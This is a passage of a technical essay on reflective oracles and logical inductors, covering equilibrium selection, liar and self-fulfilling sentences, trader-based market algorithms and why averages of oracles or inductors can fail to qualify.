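where u(1) and u(0) are the expected utilities of the two actions. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent submits the query (E, 1/2), takes action 1 if the answer is yes, and takes action 0 if it is no. A reflective oracle must therefore steer the agent to the better action, and it may steer the agent either way when the actions are equally good.

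In a game, each player i has its own machine E_i, which simulates the other players, who consult the oracle about their own machines. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the players' probabilities of choosing action 1 form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all the queries (E_i, 1/2). They then use part (ii) of the existence theorem to extend the oracle's answers to all other queries. So for every equilibrium of an ordinary game with rational payoffs, there is a reflective oracle under which the players play it.

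Suppose two friends have lost each other in a city and can't communicate. Each can wait at the station (action 1) or at the museum (action 0). Meeting at the station is worth 1 to each, meeting at the museum is worth 1/2, and missing each other is worth 0. If one friend goes to the station with probability s, the station is worth s to the other and the museum is worth (1 − s)/2. The other friend's machine therefore outputs 1 with probability 1/4 + 3s/4, which is above 1/2 when s is above 1/3. The game has three equilibria:

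| Chance that each friend goes to the station | Chance that each friend's machine outputs 1 | Expected payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

An oracle that sends both friends to the museum is just as reflective as one that sends both to the station, even though both would prefer the station. The mixed equilibrium is the worst of the three, because the friends miss each other four times out of nine.

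The two friends would do better if the oracle tossed one coin for both of them, but separate calls to a reflective oracle are independent. The calls are independent because, if repeated calls always returned the same answer, a player in Matching Pennies could make the same call as its opponent, learn the opponent's move and win every time. So the table sets the probability that each friend goes to the station, and each friend's draw is independent of the other's.

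### Where the selection happens

Neither the definition of a reflective oracle nor the proof that one exists includes a rule for choosing among consistent answers. Leike and colleagues point out that the proof uses the axiom of choice.

Any method that produces an oracle's answers must include a way to select among the consistent ones. In the method for finite sets of queries, the answers depend on which Nash equilibrium the chosen algorithm reaches.

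The limit-computable construction searches through partial oracles, and its selection among consistent answers depends on two unspecified choices. Leike and colleagues list the queries in "some computable enumeration" without saying which. When several extensions of a partial oracle pass the check, their instruction begins "Pick one". Wyeth and colleagues leave the same two choices open in their version of the search. Neither paper discusses how these choices affect a self-fulfilling query, but a small example shows that reordering the enumeration can reverse the answer.

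Let N be the machine that reverses the oracle's answer about M, so that N() = 1 − O(M, 1/2). Settle ties by always trying the lowest probability of a yes first, starting with the earliest query on the list. Now compare two enumerations that differ only in which of the queries (M, 1/2) and (N, 1/4) comes first and which comes second:

- If (M, 1/2) comes first, the search tries 0 for it. This is consistent, so M never outputs 1. N then always outputs 1, and the oracle must answer yes to (N, 1/4).
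- If (N, 1/4) comes first, the search tries 0 for that query instead. A certain no is correct only if N outputs 1 with probability at most 1/4, so the oracle must answer yes about M with probability at least 3/4. The only consistent value in that range is 1. When the search tries lower values for (M, 1/2), it eventually finds faults and backtracks until it settles on 1.

M therefore outputs 0 under the first ordering and 1 under the second, even though the rule for ties is the same. Changing the rule for ties would also change the output, since a search that tried high values first would settle on 1 under the first ordering. The order of the queries depends on how someone chose to number the programs. If this construction were used to forecast a bank run, the bank's survival could depend on that numbering.

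This is a selection rule, but its merits give no reason to choose it. Some researchers have proposed adding conditions beyond reflectivity that favour good outcomes. "Cooperative" oracles, for example, take the players' payoffs into account.

### What all reflective oracles have in common

All reflective oracles give the same answers about a machine that halts with probability 1 and never consults the oracle, except when the query's threshold equals the machine's output probability. Wyeth and colleagues extend this to sequences. If an ordinary program can calculate a probability distribution over sequences to any requested accuracy, some machine has exactly that distribution whichever reflective oracle it uses. They leave open whether any other distribution is available under every reflective oracle.

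A self-referential machine with only one fixed point, such as the liar machine, has the same output probabilities under every reflective oracle. Likewise, when two of the agents defined by Fallenstein and colleagues play one round of Matching Pennies, each chooses heads with probability 1/2 under every reflective oracle, because the game has only one equilibrium.

The oracle can also leave a machine's output probability open without any self-reference. Suppose a machine A flips a fair coin and never consults the oracle. The query (A, 1/2) falls exactly on the threshold, so the oracle may answer yes with any probability. A second machine that makes this query and returns the answer can therefore have any output probability from 0 to 1.

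The forum post *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* uses this freedom to show that the average of two possible behaviours may not itself be possible. A player asks the oracle about A and makes move 3 if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, the player asks again, then makes move 1 after a second yes or move 2 after a no. When the oracle answers yes with probability y = 1/2, moves 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities of 25, 25 and 50 per cent. When y = 1, the player always makes move 1. The average of these two behaviours is 62.5, 12.5 and 25 per cent, but no oracle produces it. Making move 1 62.5 per cent of the time requires y to be about 0.79, which gives moves 2 and 3 probabilities of about 17 and 21 per cent.

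Someone who doesn't know which oracle is in use might bet according to an average over the possible oracles, but that average may not be correct for any of them. For M, the values 0 and 1/2 are both consistent, but their average, 1/4, is not.

Oracles can also differ about machines that may never halt, and a machine that always runs forever can have any completion. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that any distribution over sequences, even one that no program could approximate, is available under some reflective oracle. No single oracle makes them all available, because there are uncountably many distributions and only countably many machines.

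This freedom helps when players have to learn each other's strategies. In repeated Matching Pennies, a player who maximises expected payoff has a reason to randomise only if heads and tails look exactly equally good. Foster and Young argued in 2001 that adding small random amounts to the payoffs almost always prevents such ties, so rational players will not learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their countable class of games does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs. They add that a player's beliefs average over machines that may not halt, so the oracle can adjust those beliefs through the missing probability until the two actions tie exactly.

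### Why machines that share an oracle agree

Wyeth and colleagues write that a reflective oracle "selects a commonly-known fixed point" for players who reason about each other. All machines that query the oracle about M use the same table entry. If that entry is yes with certainty, they all treat M as a machine that outputs 1, and M does output 1 because it uses that entry too. They agree without communicating and without any argument that 1 is a better answer than 0.

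Suppose instead that the two lost friends have different reflective oracles, the first with the entries for the museum equilibrium and the second with the entries for the station equilibrium. The first friend goes to the museum and the second to the station, each expecting to meet the other. Both predictions are wrong, and both friends get 0. Both oracles still satisfy the definition, because reflectivity guarantees correct answers only about machines that run with the same oracle, and each friend used theirs to predict someone who consults a different one.

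The model thus assumes the coordination that it appears to produce. Classical game theory has the same gap, since it assumes that the players expect the same equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues depart from the classical approach by making the players ordinary programs within the environment, so nobody has to list them separately, but the table still contains the players' shared expectation.

Wyeth and colleagues consider players who must learn each other's strategies and whose initial beliefs cover every strategy a machine with the oracle can compute. If such players repeat a known game indefinitely and maximise expected payoff given their beliefs, their play eventually comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. This improves on assuming equilibrium from the start, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium they approach, and the class of strategies is still defined by one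 shared oracle.

Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for human players. They consider it more sensible when a single agent uses one oracle to model both itself and its environment. In that case, they expect the results about learning to hold even if the environment never consults an oracle, as long as a machine with the agent's oracle could simulate the environment. They also suggest, more speculatively, that a shared oracle might describe members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The comparison with culture is reasonable, because people who share a convention, such as driving on the left, also expect the same equilibrium. But a convention's history can explain why people drive on the left in one country and on the right in another, while a reflective oracle has no history to explain its choice among consistent answers.

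## How does a logical inductor form beliefs about its own beliefs?

Unlike a reflective oracle, which has no history, a logical inductor begins with poor answers and revises them every day, as new proofs arrive and as bets against its earlier answers win or lose. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues designed it in *Logical Induction* (2016) to model reasoners that lack the time to work out everything they could in principle prove. For example, someone may know how to compute the 87,653rd digit of π without knowing whether it is a 7.

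Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies that it is, because every statement implies a mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues drop this requirement. Their reasoner may hold inconsistent probabilities for a while, provided that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profit from them.

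### Sentences as shares

On each day n, the inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. A share in a sentence φ pays 1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.7 can be read as a probability of 0.7.

The facts come from a deductive process, which is a program that publishes a growing list of proven sentences. On day n, for example, the list might hold every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

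A trader is a betting strategy that specifies, on each day n, how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. It must do this in time polynomial in n. It gives each quantity as a formula whose variables are the prices up to and including day n. One trader might compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", then buy the cheaper and sell the more expensive in quantities equal to the price gap. If φ costs 0.5 and "not not φ" costs 0.6, it buys a tenth of a share of φ for 0.05 and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 0.06. The payoffs of the two holdings cancel whether φ is true or false, so the trader gains 0.01 without any information about φ.

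Submitting formulas lets an efficient trader respond to today's prices even if computing those prices takes far longer than the trader has. The formulas may use addition, multiplication, maxima and reciprocals of numbers that are at least 1, all of which are continuous.

### What counts as exploiting the market

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.5 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the deductive process proves the sentence, every share is worth 1. The trader then gains 0.5 a day indefinitely, having risked only what it spent before the proof.

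A trader can profit from shares in sentences that are never proved. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of φ at 0.2 and ten of ψ at 0.3, for a total of 5. If the deductive process then proves "φ or ψ", the holdings are worth at least 10, even if it never proves φ or ψ individually.

A market is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A world assigns true or false to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem published by then true. A trader that keeps placing larger bets before the earlier ones pay out does not exploit the market, because its possible losses in plausible worlds also grow without limit.

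Garrabrant and colleagues derive all their results from this one criterion, usually by describing a trader that would exploit any market without the desired property. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, a trader could exploit the market by buying low and selling high forever, so the price of each sentence must converge. By similar reasoning, the limiting prices must obey the laws of probability.

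The criterion also makes prices run ahead of proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but runs extremely slowly, and there is no general proof that it behaves this way. Let φ_n be the sentence that it does so on input n. A trader could buy a share of φ_n whenever the price on day n is below 0.99, then wait for the proof of that sentence before buying again. It never risks more than 1 and gains at least 0.01 on each purchase. To prevent endless purchases, the price of φ_n on day n must eventually stay at 0.99 or above. The same argument works for every number below 1, so the price tends to 1, although the proof of φ_n may arrive long after day n. (A full proof replaces the sharp cut-off at 0.99 with a gradual one, so that the trader is continuous.)

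### How the algorithm sets prices

An algorithm that satisfies the criterion must prevent infinitely many traders from exploiting its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues combine these traders into one large trader and set each day's prices so that this trader can make almost no profit from that day's trades.

Consider first how a market maker can set prices against a single trader whose formulas for the day are known. Start with any prices for the sentences that the trader mentions. Raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lower it by the number it would sell, and cut off the result at 0 and 1:

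new price of φ = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T(φ))),

where V(φ) is the old price and T(φ) is the number of shares bought at the old prices, which is negative for a sale. Adding shares to prices is an odd operation, but it is continuous because the trader's formulas are, and it maps a finite-dimensional cube to itself. By Brouwer's theorem, some list of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys a sentence only if it already costs 1 and sells a sentence only if it already costs 0. Neither trade can make a profit, whichever sentences are true.

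The exact fixed-point prices may be irrational, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trade on day n gains at most 2^−n in any world. Such a list exists near the fixed point because the trade varies continuously with the prices. Over all days, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1.

The next component caps a given trader's losses at a budget b. It scales down each day's trade so that the trader's holdings are never worth less than −b in any plausible world, and it cancels all further trades if they have already fallen that far. Past gains add to the money available, so a successful trader can place larger bets.

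A trading firm then adds up the trades of all the efficient traders. No program can determine in general which programs are efficient, so the firm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. Each day, it runs each active program for the number of steps given by its polynomial and ignores the program for that day if it hasn't produced a valid strategy by then. The firm includes the k-th trader with every whole-number budget b and gives each version a weight of 2^−(k+b). It can calculate this infinite sum because the k-th trader starts on day k, so only finitely many are active at once, and because all budgets too large to affect a trader give the same trades.

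With these weights, all the budgeted traders together can lose at most 2. If any efficient trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted versions would too. The firm would then receive a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gains, minus losses of at most 2, so it would also exploit the market. But the market maker keeps the firm's total gains below 1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

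### Prices as the subject of sentences

This algorithm is an ordinary program, so arithmetic can describe it. For example, one arithmetical sentence expresses the claim that the program prices φ above 0.7 on day 50. This sentence can be written from a description of the program without running it, and on day 50 the market must price it along with φ. Gödel's diagonal lemma also provides sentences about their own prices. The lemma is the logical counterpart of the recursion theorem that gives the program D access to its own text.

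The market maker searches for prices at which the combined trade gains almost nothing in any world, including worlds where a sentence about today's prices has the wrong truth value. It can therefore find these prices without interpreting such sentences or computing how the truth of any sentence depends on its price. The fixed point it approximates is different from a forecast p with f(p) = p.

A logical inductor's beliefs about its own prices are shaped by its traders' gains and losses. Once day n is over, its prices are fixed rational numbers, and the deductive process can eventually recompute them and prove or refute sentences about them. Traders that bet correctly on those sentences then have more to spend on later sentences of the same kind.

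### Introspection

Let φ_n be the sentence "the n-th digit of π is a 7". If no efficient method predicts the digits, the price of φ_n on day n tends to 0.1. Now let ψ_n be the sentence "the price of φ_n on day n is between 0.05 and 0.15". An inductor with accurate beliefs about its own beliefs should price ψ_n near 1 on day n.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it eventually does, up to a small tolerance. Choose any efficiently computable tolerances δ_n that shrink to 0, such as 1/n. There are then error bounds ε_n, also shrinking to 0, for which the following holds on every day n:

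- If the price of φ_n is inside the interval by more than δ_n at both ends, the price of ψ_n is above 1 − ε_n.
- If the price of φ_n is outside the interval by more than δ_n, the price of ψ_n is below ε_n.

On day 1,000, with a tolerance of 0.001, the first condition applies when the price of φ_n is between 0.051 and 0.149. If the price of φ_n were 0.0502, the theorem would not restrict the price of ψ_n.

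A trader can enforce this because its formulas include today's price of φ_n, which determines whether ψ_n is true. If ψ_n costs 0.6 while the price of φ_n is well inside the interval, the trader buys ψ_n and eventually gains 0.4 per share. Near the ends of the interval, the trader must reduce its order towards zero because its formulas have to be continuous, so it can't correct every error there.

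The theorem applies to any sequence of sentences that an efficient program can generate. It gives no guarantee about a particular sentence on a particular day, because ε_n may be close to 1 until the market has learned to price sentences about its own prices.

### The liar sentence

Let χ_n be the sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 0.3". To avoid contradicting the introspection theorem, the price of χ_n must fall within the theorem's tolerance around 0.3, where the theorem guarantees nothing. If χ_n were priced at 0.2, for example, the market would have to put a price near 1 on the claim that the price of χ_n is below 0.3, but that claim is χ_n itself.

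Garrabrant and colleagues call the general result paradox resistance. For any rational p strictly between 0 and 1, if each sentence χ_n says that its own price on day n is below p, then that price tends to p as n grows.

Suppose the price of χ_n were below 0.29 on infinitely many days. A trader could buy one share of χ_n when the price is 0.29 or less, none when it is 0.295 or more, and a proportionate fraction in between. Whenever it buys, the price is below 0.3, so χ_n is true. Each share costs at most 0.295 and eventually pays 1, a gain of at least 0.705.

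The payment may take a long time to arrive, because the deductive process must first reproduce the prices of day n. The trader therefore limits its unpaid holdings to one share in total, so it never has more than 0.295 at risk. To stay efficient, it stops each check for proofs after n steps. This can delay the discovery that a share has paid, but it can't falsely report a payment. Every χ_n concerns the result of a finite calculation, so the deductive process eventually proves or refutes it, and the trader can buy again. If the price were below 0.29 on infinitely many days, the trader's gains would grow without limit. The criterion forbids this, so there can be only finitely many such days.

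The opposite trader sells χ_n when its price is above 0.305, increasing to a full share at 0.31. At those prices χ_n is false, so the trader keeps at least 0.305 per share. The price can therefore exceed 0.31 on only finitely many days. The same argument works for any margin smaller than 0.01, so the price tends to 0.3.

This result concerns the price of each χ_n on day n. Once the deductive process proves or refutes χ_n, the price of χ_n moves to 1 or 0.

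### Which side of 0.3?

If the price is 0.2999, χ_n is true and a share is worth 1, but if the price is 0.3, χ_n is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought at every price below 0.3 and sold at every other price would therefore always profit. The market maker could not set a price against this trader, because the adjustment would raise every price below 0.3 and lower every other price. The trader is another form of the modified program D. The continuity rule excludes it, because a continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at a higher price must do neither at some price in between.

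A continuous trader might order 100(0.3 − q) shares at price q, up to a limit of one share in either direction. It would buy a full share at 0.29, a tenth of a share at 0.299 and a hundredth at 0.2999. If this were the only trader on day 10, the market maker could choose any price at which the trade gains at most 2^−10 (about 0.001), which allows prices from about 0.29999 to 0.30003. The trader would profit at every price in this range except 0.3, where it orders nothing, but its orders are too small to earn much.

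A steeper formula would narrow the range, and traders may use steeper formulas each day. But because each formula is continuous, some prices on any given day are still close enough to 0.3 to make the trader's gains negligible.

Other traders profit if the price is on one side of 0.3 too often. Suppose the price were always 0.3 or slightly more. Every χ_n would be false, and a trader could gain about 0.3 per share by selling a small amount each day regardless of the price. Its sales would also lower the price. If it sold 0.001 of a share alongside the trader described above, their orders would balance at 0.29999, where χ_n is true, and the seller would lose about 0.7 per share.

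Buying or selling every day breaks even if χ_n is true on 30 per cent of days. The seller, for example, gains 0.3 on the 70 per cent of days when χ_n is false and loses 0.7 on the rest. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the proportion of true sentences must keep returning arbitrarily close to p, here 0.3, although their theorem does not guarantee that it settles there. No efficient trader can profit indefinitely from a pattern in the days on which χ_n is true.

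### Deferring to later prices

The criterion also relates today's prices to the prices the market expects later. Let f(n) be a later day, such as day 2n. For any efficiently generated sequence of sentences φ_n, the gap between the price of φ_n on day n and the market's day-n expectation of its price on day f(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. This expectation is an average computed from the market's prices for sentences about the later price. For large n, if the market gave equal chances to later prices of 0.9 and 0.3, the price on day n would be close to 0.6.

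A stronger theorem, called self-trust, is roughly that the current value of φ_n, given that its later price will exceed p, is at least p. Even if φ_n has a price of only 0.1 today, its value given a later price above 0.95 is at least about 0.95.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this trust as strong, but unconditional trust would be a mistake. Let φ_n now be the sentence "the price of φ_n on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If that price is exactly 0.5, φ_n is certainly false, so deferring to the price would be wrong.

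The theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp condition "the later price is above p" with a weight w. The weight is 0 if the later price is p or less, and it rises continuously to 1 as the price exceeds p by a small margin. Counting φ_n as 1 if true and 0 if false, the theorem states that, in the limit,

E(φ_n × w) ≥ p × E(w),

where E is the market's expectation on day n. For the paradoxical sentence, the later price will be very close to 0.5. If p is 0.49 and the margin is much smaller than 0.01, prices slightly below and slightly above 0.5 both receive full weight. The theorem then values φ_n at no less than about 0.49, which is reasonable because φ_n is true on one side of 0.5 and false on the other.

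If p is 0.5 instead, w is positive only when φ_n is false, so the left side tends to 0. The inequality can hold only if E(w) also tends to 0, which means the market expects the later price to exceed 0.5 by a negligible amount, if at all. So the inductor generally defers to its later prices, but not when the exact later price would reveal that the sentence is false.

### The liar under both constructions

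The closest equivalent of χ_n for a reflective oracle is a machine that queries the oracle about whether the machine itself outputs 1 with probability above 0.3, then outputs 0 if the oracle returns yes and 1 if it returns no. Every reflective oracle returns yes to this query with probability 0.7, so the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3. A logical inductor prices χ_n near 0.3, and the proportion of days on which the price is 0.3 or more repeatedly comes close to 70 per cent. The two constructions agree because 0.3 is the only consistent probability for this version of the liar.

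For the machine, 0.3 is the true probability of a 1, but each χ_n is either true or false, and running the algorithm through day n would show which. If χ_n is true, a price of 0.29999 is wrong by about 0.7. Reflective Solomonoff induction makes the same kind of error when D runs forever.

A logical inductor can be computable because the criterion permits such errors. The proof that no reflective oracle is computable used the program C. A similar program can calculate a logical inductor's price for a sentence about the program's own output and make that sentence false whenever the price is high. This causes no contradiction, because the criterion allows individual prices to be wrong as long as efficient traders cannot exploit the errors indefinitely.

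The algorithm is still far too slow to use. It tries one list of prices after another, and for each list it must check every combination of truth values, which is about a million combinations for a trade that mentions 20 sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and do not intend the algorithm for practical use. Admitting only faster traders, such as those that run in linear time, would speed it up, but the market would learn fewer patterns.

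The guarantees also differ in scope. Reflectivity applies to every query, so an oracle that answered one liar query with the wrong probability would not be reflective. The theorems about logical inductors describe prices only in the limit, so a price of 0.9 for χ_50 on day 50 would not violate them.

There is also no general way to calculate how long a provable sentence's price will take to settle near 1. Suppose a program could calculate, for any provable sentence, a day after which its price stays within a given distance of 1. One could then test whether any sentence φ is provable by searching for a proof while watching φ's price. If φ is provable, the search eventually finds a proof. If it isn't, its price converges to a number below 1, so the price will eventually be too low for a provable sentence at that date. But no program can decide provability for every sentence of a theory that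 can describe all computations.

Reflective oracles and logical inductors both have to handle sharp thresholds, but they restrict different things. A reflective oracle limits the information a machine can get about a probability, but not how sharply the machine's output may depend on that information. Sentences such as χ_n may compare a logical inductor's exact prices with sharp thresholds, and only the traders have to respond to prices continuously.

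Garrabrant and colleagues mention two variations that would make logical inductors and reflective oracles more alike. In the first, traders could submit relations that permit a range of trades at the same prices. Kakutani's theorem applies to such relations if the permitted trades form convex sets, and the existence proof for reflective oracles uses the same theorem. In the second, the market could hide its prices and let traders draw random truth values for each sentence, which would come up true with probability equal to the sentence's price. A trader would then have to infer the prices from these draws, and could never be certain that a price was exactly 0.3.

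## Does logical induction settle which self-fulfilling answer is given?

A logical inductor prices the liar sentence χ_n near 0.3 because traders would profit from any other lasting price. Traders have fewer ways to profit from a self-fulfilling sentence. Let τ_n be the sentence "the price of τ_n on day n is above 1/2", which also exists by Gödel's diagonal lemma. τ_n is true if its price on day n is 0.95 and false if that price is 0.05. τ_n is the counterpart of the machine M, which repeats the oracle's answer about itself.

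Garrabrant and colleagues' paradox resistance theorem covers only the liar. The conclusions about τ_n below are inferences from their criterion and algorithm, not theorems in their paper.

### Three places for the price

The price of τ_n can be between 0.51 and 0.99 on only finitely many days. τ_n is true for every such day n, so a trader could buy a share and gain at least 0.01 once the deductive process has recomputed that day's price. If there were infinitely many such days, a continuous version of this trader with a limit on its unpaid shares would exploit the market, as with the liar. Similarly, a trader that sells at prices between 0.01 and 0.49 rules out that range on all but finitely many days.

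Both arguments work for any smaller margin, so the price of τ_n on day n must eventually be close to 0, 1/2 or 1, though which one could vary from day to day. These are also the three consistent probabilities for M.

We still need to check that the criterion allows all three. To get prices near 1, we restrict the market maker to prices from 3/4 to 1 for τ_n. Every τ_n is then true. Brouwer's theorem still applies to the smaller range, but the price can now get stuck at 3/4 while the trading firm is selling. The firm loses 1/4 on each share it sells at that price.

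These losses limit how much the firm can sell. Its budgets stop it from losing more than 2 in total in any plausible world, and worlds in which every τ_n is true are always plausible. Its other trades gain at most 1 in total, so it can lose at most 3 on τ_n and therefore sells at most 12 shares over all time. Even in a world where every τ_n was false, those sales would gain at most 9, and its total gain would be at most 10. The firm does not exploit the market, so no efficient trader does. The market is therefore a logical inductor, and its prices for τ_n never fall below 3/4 and so must tend to 1.

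By the same calculation, restricting the prices to the range from 0 to 1/4 produces an inductor whose answer is no every day. The market maker could also switch between the two ranges on any computable schedule, making the answer, for example, yes on even days and no on odd days. So the criterion doesn't require the answer to converge.

If the price were exactly 1/2 every day, every τ_n would be false, and a trader that sold one share a day would gain 1/2 each time. But suppose the market maker chooses the price based on the firm's order. If the firm is buying, the market maker sets the price at exactly 1/2, which makes τ_n false. If the firm is selling, it sets the price just above 1/2, which makes τ_n true but hardly changes the order. The firm loses about 1/2 per share either way. It can then trade only about 6 shares of τ_n in total, and its gains stay below about 4 in any world.

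This third inductor treats τ_n much like a liar sentence, and for the same reason the proportion of true sentences must keep returning arbitrarily close to 1/2.

### What decides in the concrete algorithm

The original market maker has no such restrictions. On day n, it enumerates all possible lists of prices and stops at "the first one that works" to within a tolerance of 2^−n.

A trader can use the definition of τ_n by ordering 100(q − 1/2) shares at price q, up to one share in either direction, so that it buys above 1/2 and sells below. If it were the only trader on day 10, the market maker could accept any price within about 0.001 of 0 or 1, or within about 0.00002 of 1/2. At exactly 0, 1/2 or 1, the trader would gain nothing. Its trades rule out the prices in between, but the order in which the market maker enumerates prices determines which of the three remaining regions the price falls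 in. If 0 comes before the other acceptable prices, the market maker chooses 0 and the answer is no.

Traders with no information about τ_n can also determine which answer is given. Their influence depends on their money, and the money they start with depends on their place in the enumeration of traders. Under the trading firm's weights, the first trader can lose at most 1 across all its budgets, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on.

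Take a simplified market with two traders. Each day, the yes trader spends a fifth of its money on shares of τ_n, and the no trader risks a fifth of its money by selling them. (Both cap their orders at prices very close to 0 or 1, to keep their formulas continuous.) If the yes trader has w and the no trader has v, they order 0.2w/q and 0.2v/(1 − q) shares at price q. The orders balance at

q = w/(w + v),

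so the price is the yes trader's share of the money. Suppose that the yes trader comes first on the list, that they start on day 10, when the tolerance of 2^−n is small enough to ignore, and that each bet pays out before the next day.

| Day | Yes trader's money | No trader's money | Price of τ_n | τ_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | true |
| 11 | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.73 | true |
| 12 | 1.18 | 0.32 | 0.79 | true |
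| 13 | 1.24 | 0.26 | 0.83 | true |

The yes trader wins because it started with more money, enough to put the price above 1/2 and make τ_n true. Its winnings then push the next price higher. If the two traders swapped places on the list, the prices would be 0.33, 0.27, 0.21 and 0.17, and all four sentences would be false.

Traders further down the list start with at most 1/2 in total. If all of them joined on day 14 and bet on no in the same way, the price would still be about 0.65. But a trader that had made money on other questions could reverse the pattern. If one joined with 3 earned by predicting the outputs of programs, and bet on no, the price would fall to about 0.29, which would make τ_n false and the trader's bet correct. So the answer to a self-fulfilling question can depend on which traders made money on unrelated questions.

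On the earliest days, the order in which the market maker enumerates prices can matter more than how much money the traders have. Suppose the same two traders start on day 2, the yes trader with 1 and the no trader with 0.50. The tolerance is now 1/4, so a price of 0.4 is acceptable as well as 0.67, because at 0.4 the two traders together buy a third of a share and could gain at most 0.2. If the market maker reaches 0.4 first, τ_2 is false and the yes trader loses its stake. If it then reaches 0.45 first on day 3, which the tolerance of 1/8 also permits, the yes trader ends that day with 0.64 and the no trader with 0.66, so two arbitrary choices have erased the yes trader's initial lead.

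Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm depends on the enumerations of traders and rational numbers, but only to explain why its running time is underspecified. For τ_n, these enumerations also affect the answer. Similarly, in the limit-computable construction of a reflective oracle, reordering the queries could reverse the answer about M. One difference is that a logical inductor's price, such as 0.83 on day 13, can be traced back to the bets that produced it, although those bets still depend on an arbitrary enumeration.

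### Two inductors, two sentences

An inductor that answers yes to τ_n and one that answers no are evaluating different sentences. τ_n refers to its own price, so it has to contain a description of the program that sets that price. Changing the traders' weights changes the program, and therefore the sentence. With reflective oracles, by contrast, the text of M stays the same and only the oracle changes.

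Let Y be an inductor that always answers yes about its own sentences, and let Z be one that always answers no about its own. Z can also price Y's sentences, which are not self-fulfilling for Z because Z's prices don't affect what Y computes. Every one of Y's sentences is provable, and an efficient program can list them in order. Z's price for the n-th sentence on day n therefore tends to 1, as it would for any such sequence of theorems. Z learns that Y answers yes while still answering no about itself, and both are correct about their own sentences.

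One could try to give both inductors the same sentence by adding a symbol to the language that means "the market price". The deductive process would then have to output the symbol's values, which would differ between Y and Z, so the same sentence would depend on different facts for each inductor.

### How far two inductors can differ

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's price for a sentence converges to 1 if its theory proves the sentence and to 0 if the theory refutes it. Two inductors over the same theory therefore agree in the limit on every sentence the theory settles. This includes each τ_n, whichever inductor it describes, because a finite calculation decides it. The day-n prices of self-fulfilling sentences can thus follow different patterns in different inductors, even though the inductors agree on each sentence in the limit.

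By contrast, the criterion does not determine the limiting price of an undecidable sentence, such as the claim that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute if its theorems are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that this price lies strictly between 0 and 1. The budget argument for τ_n shows why. Suppose the market maker holds the price of an undecidable sentence φ at 0.2 forever. Worlds where φ is false always remain plausible, and the firm can lose at most 3 on φ in them, so it can never hold more than 15 shares. If φ is true, those shares gain at most 12. The worlds where φ is true limit selling in the same way. The firm's gains are therefore bounded, so this market is a logical inductor, and so is one that holds φ at 0.9.

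Someone who has no reason to prefer one inductor to another might average their prices. Scott Garrabrant shows in *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* that the average can fail to be a logical inductor. (A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members.) His proof uses liar sentences:

1. Let P be any logical inductor, and let χ_n now be the sentence "P's price for χ_n on day n is below 1/2". By paradox resistance, P's price for χ_n on day n tends to 1/2.
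2. Suppose that computing this price takes f(n) steps. Build a second inductor P′ with the usual algorithm, but admit all traders that run in time polynomial in f(n). These include all the efficient traders, so P′ is also a logical inductor.
3. The extra traders have time to compute P's price on day n and see whether χ_n is true. To avoid exploitation, P′ must price χ_n close to 1 when it is true and close to 0 when it is false.
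4. The average of the two prices is then close to 3/4 when χ_n is true and close to 1/4 when it is false.

An efficient trader can't work out on its own whether χ_n is true, but it can tell from the average market's price. It buys a share when the price is near 3/4 or sells one when the price is near 1/4, waits until χ_n is proved or disproved, and repeats. Each round gains about 1/4, so the trader exploits the average market. The prices of P′ also reveal whether χ_n is true, but they are so close to 0 and 1 that a trader can gain almost nothing. Averaging them with P's prices, which are near 1/2, moves them far enough from 0 and 1 to make the trade profitable.

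The two inductors in this proof have very different computing power. In a comment below the post, a reader asks whether averages would still be logical inductors if the traders in each market could see the other market's prices. The proof does not rule this out, because traders who saw P′'s prices would know on day n whether χ_n was true, and P could no longer price it near 1/2.

Sam Eisenstat, who had posed the original question, then asked in a comment on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* whether the set of limiting prices is convex. A reply explains why it is not. A logical inductor is a computable market, so there are only countably many inductors and limits. Two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages, one for each real weight between 0 and 1, so most of these averages cannot be the limit of any inductor.

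The reply leaves open what happens when the weights are rational or computable. We have to ask whether such an average is the limit of some logical inductor, because prices that never change cannot form a logical inductor themselves. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* explains that a trader could buy more and more shares in sentences with lower and lower prices, so its best-case value would grow without limit.

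## Which forecast does a forecaster choose if it treats its report as a cause, as evidence, or as neither?

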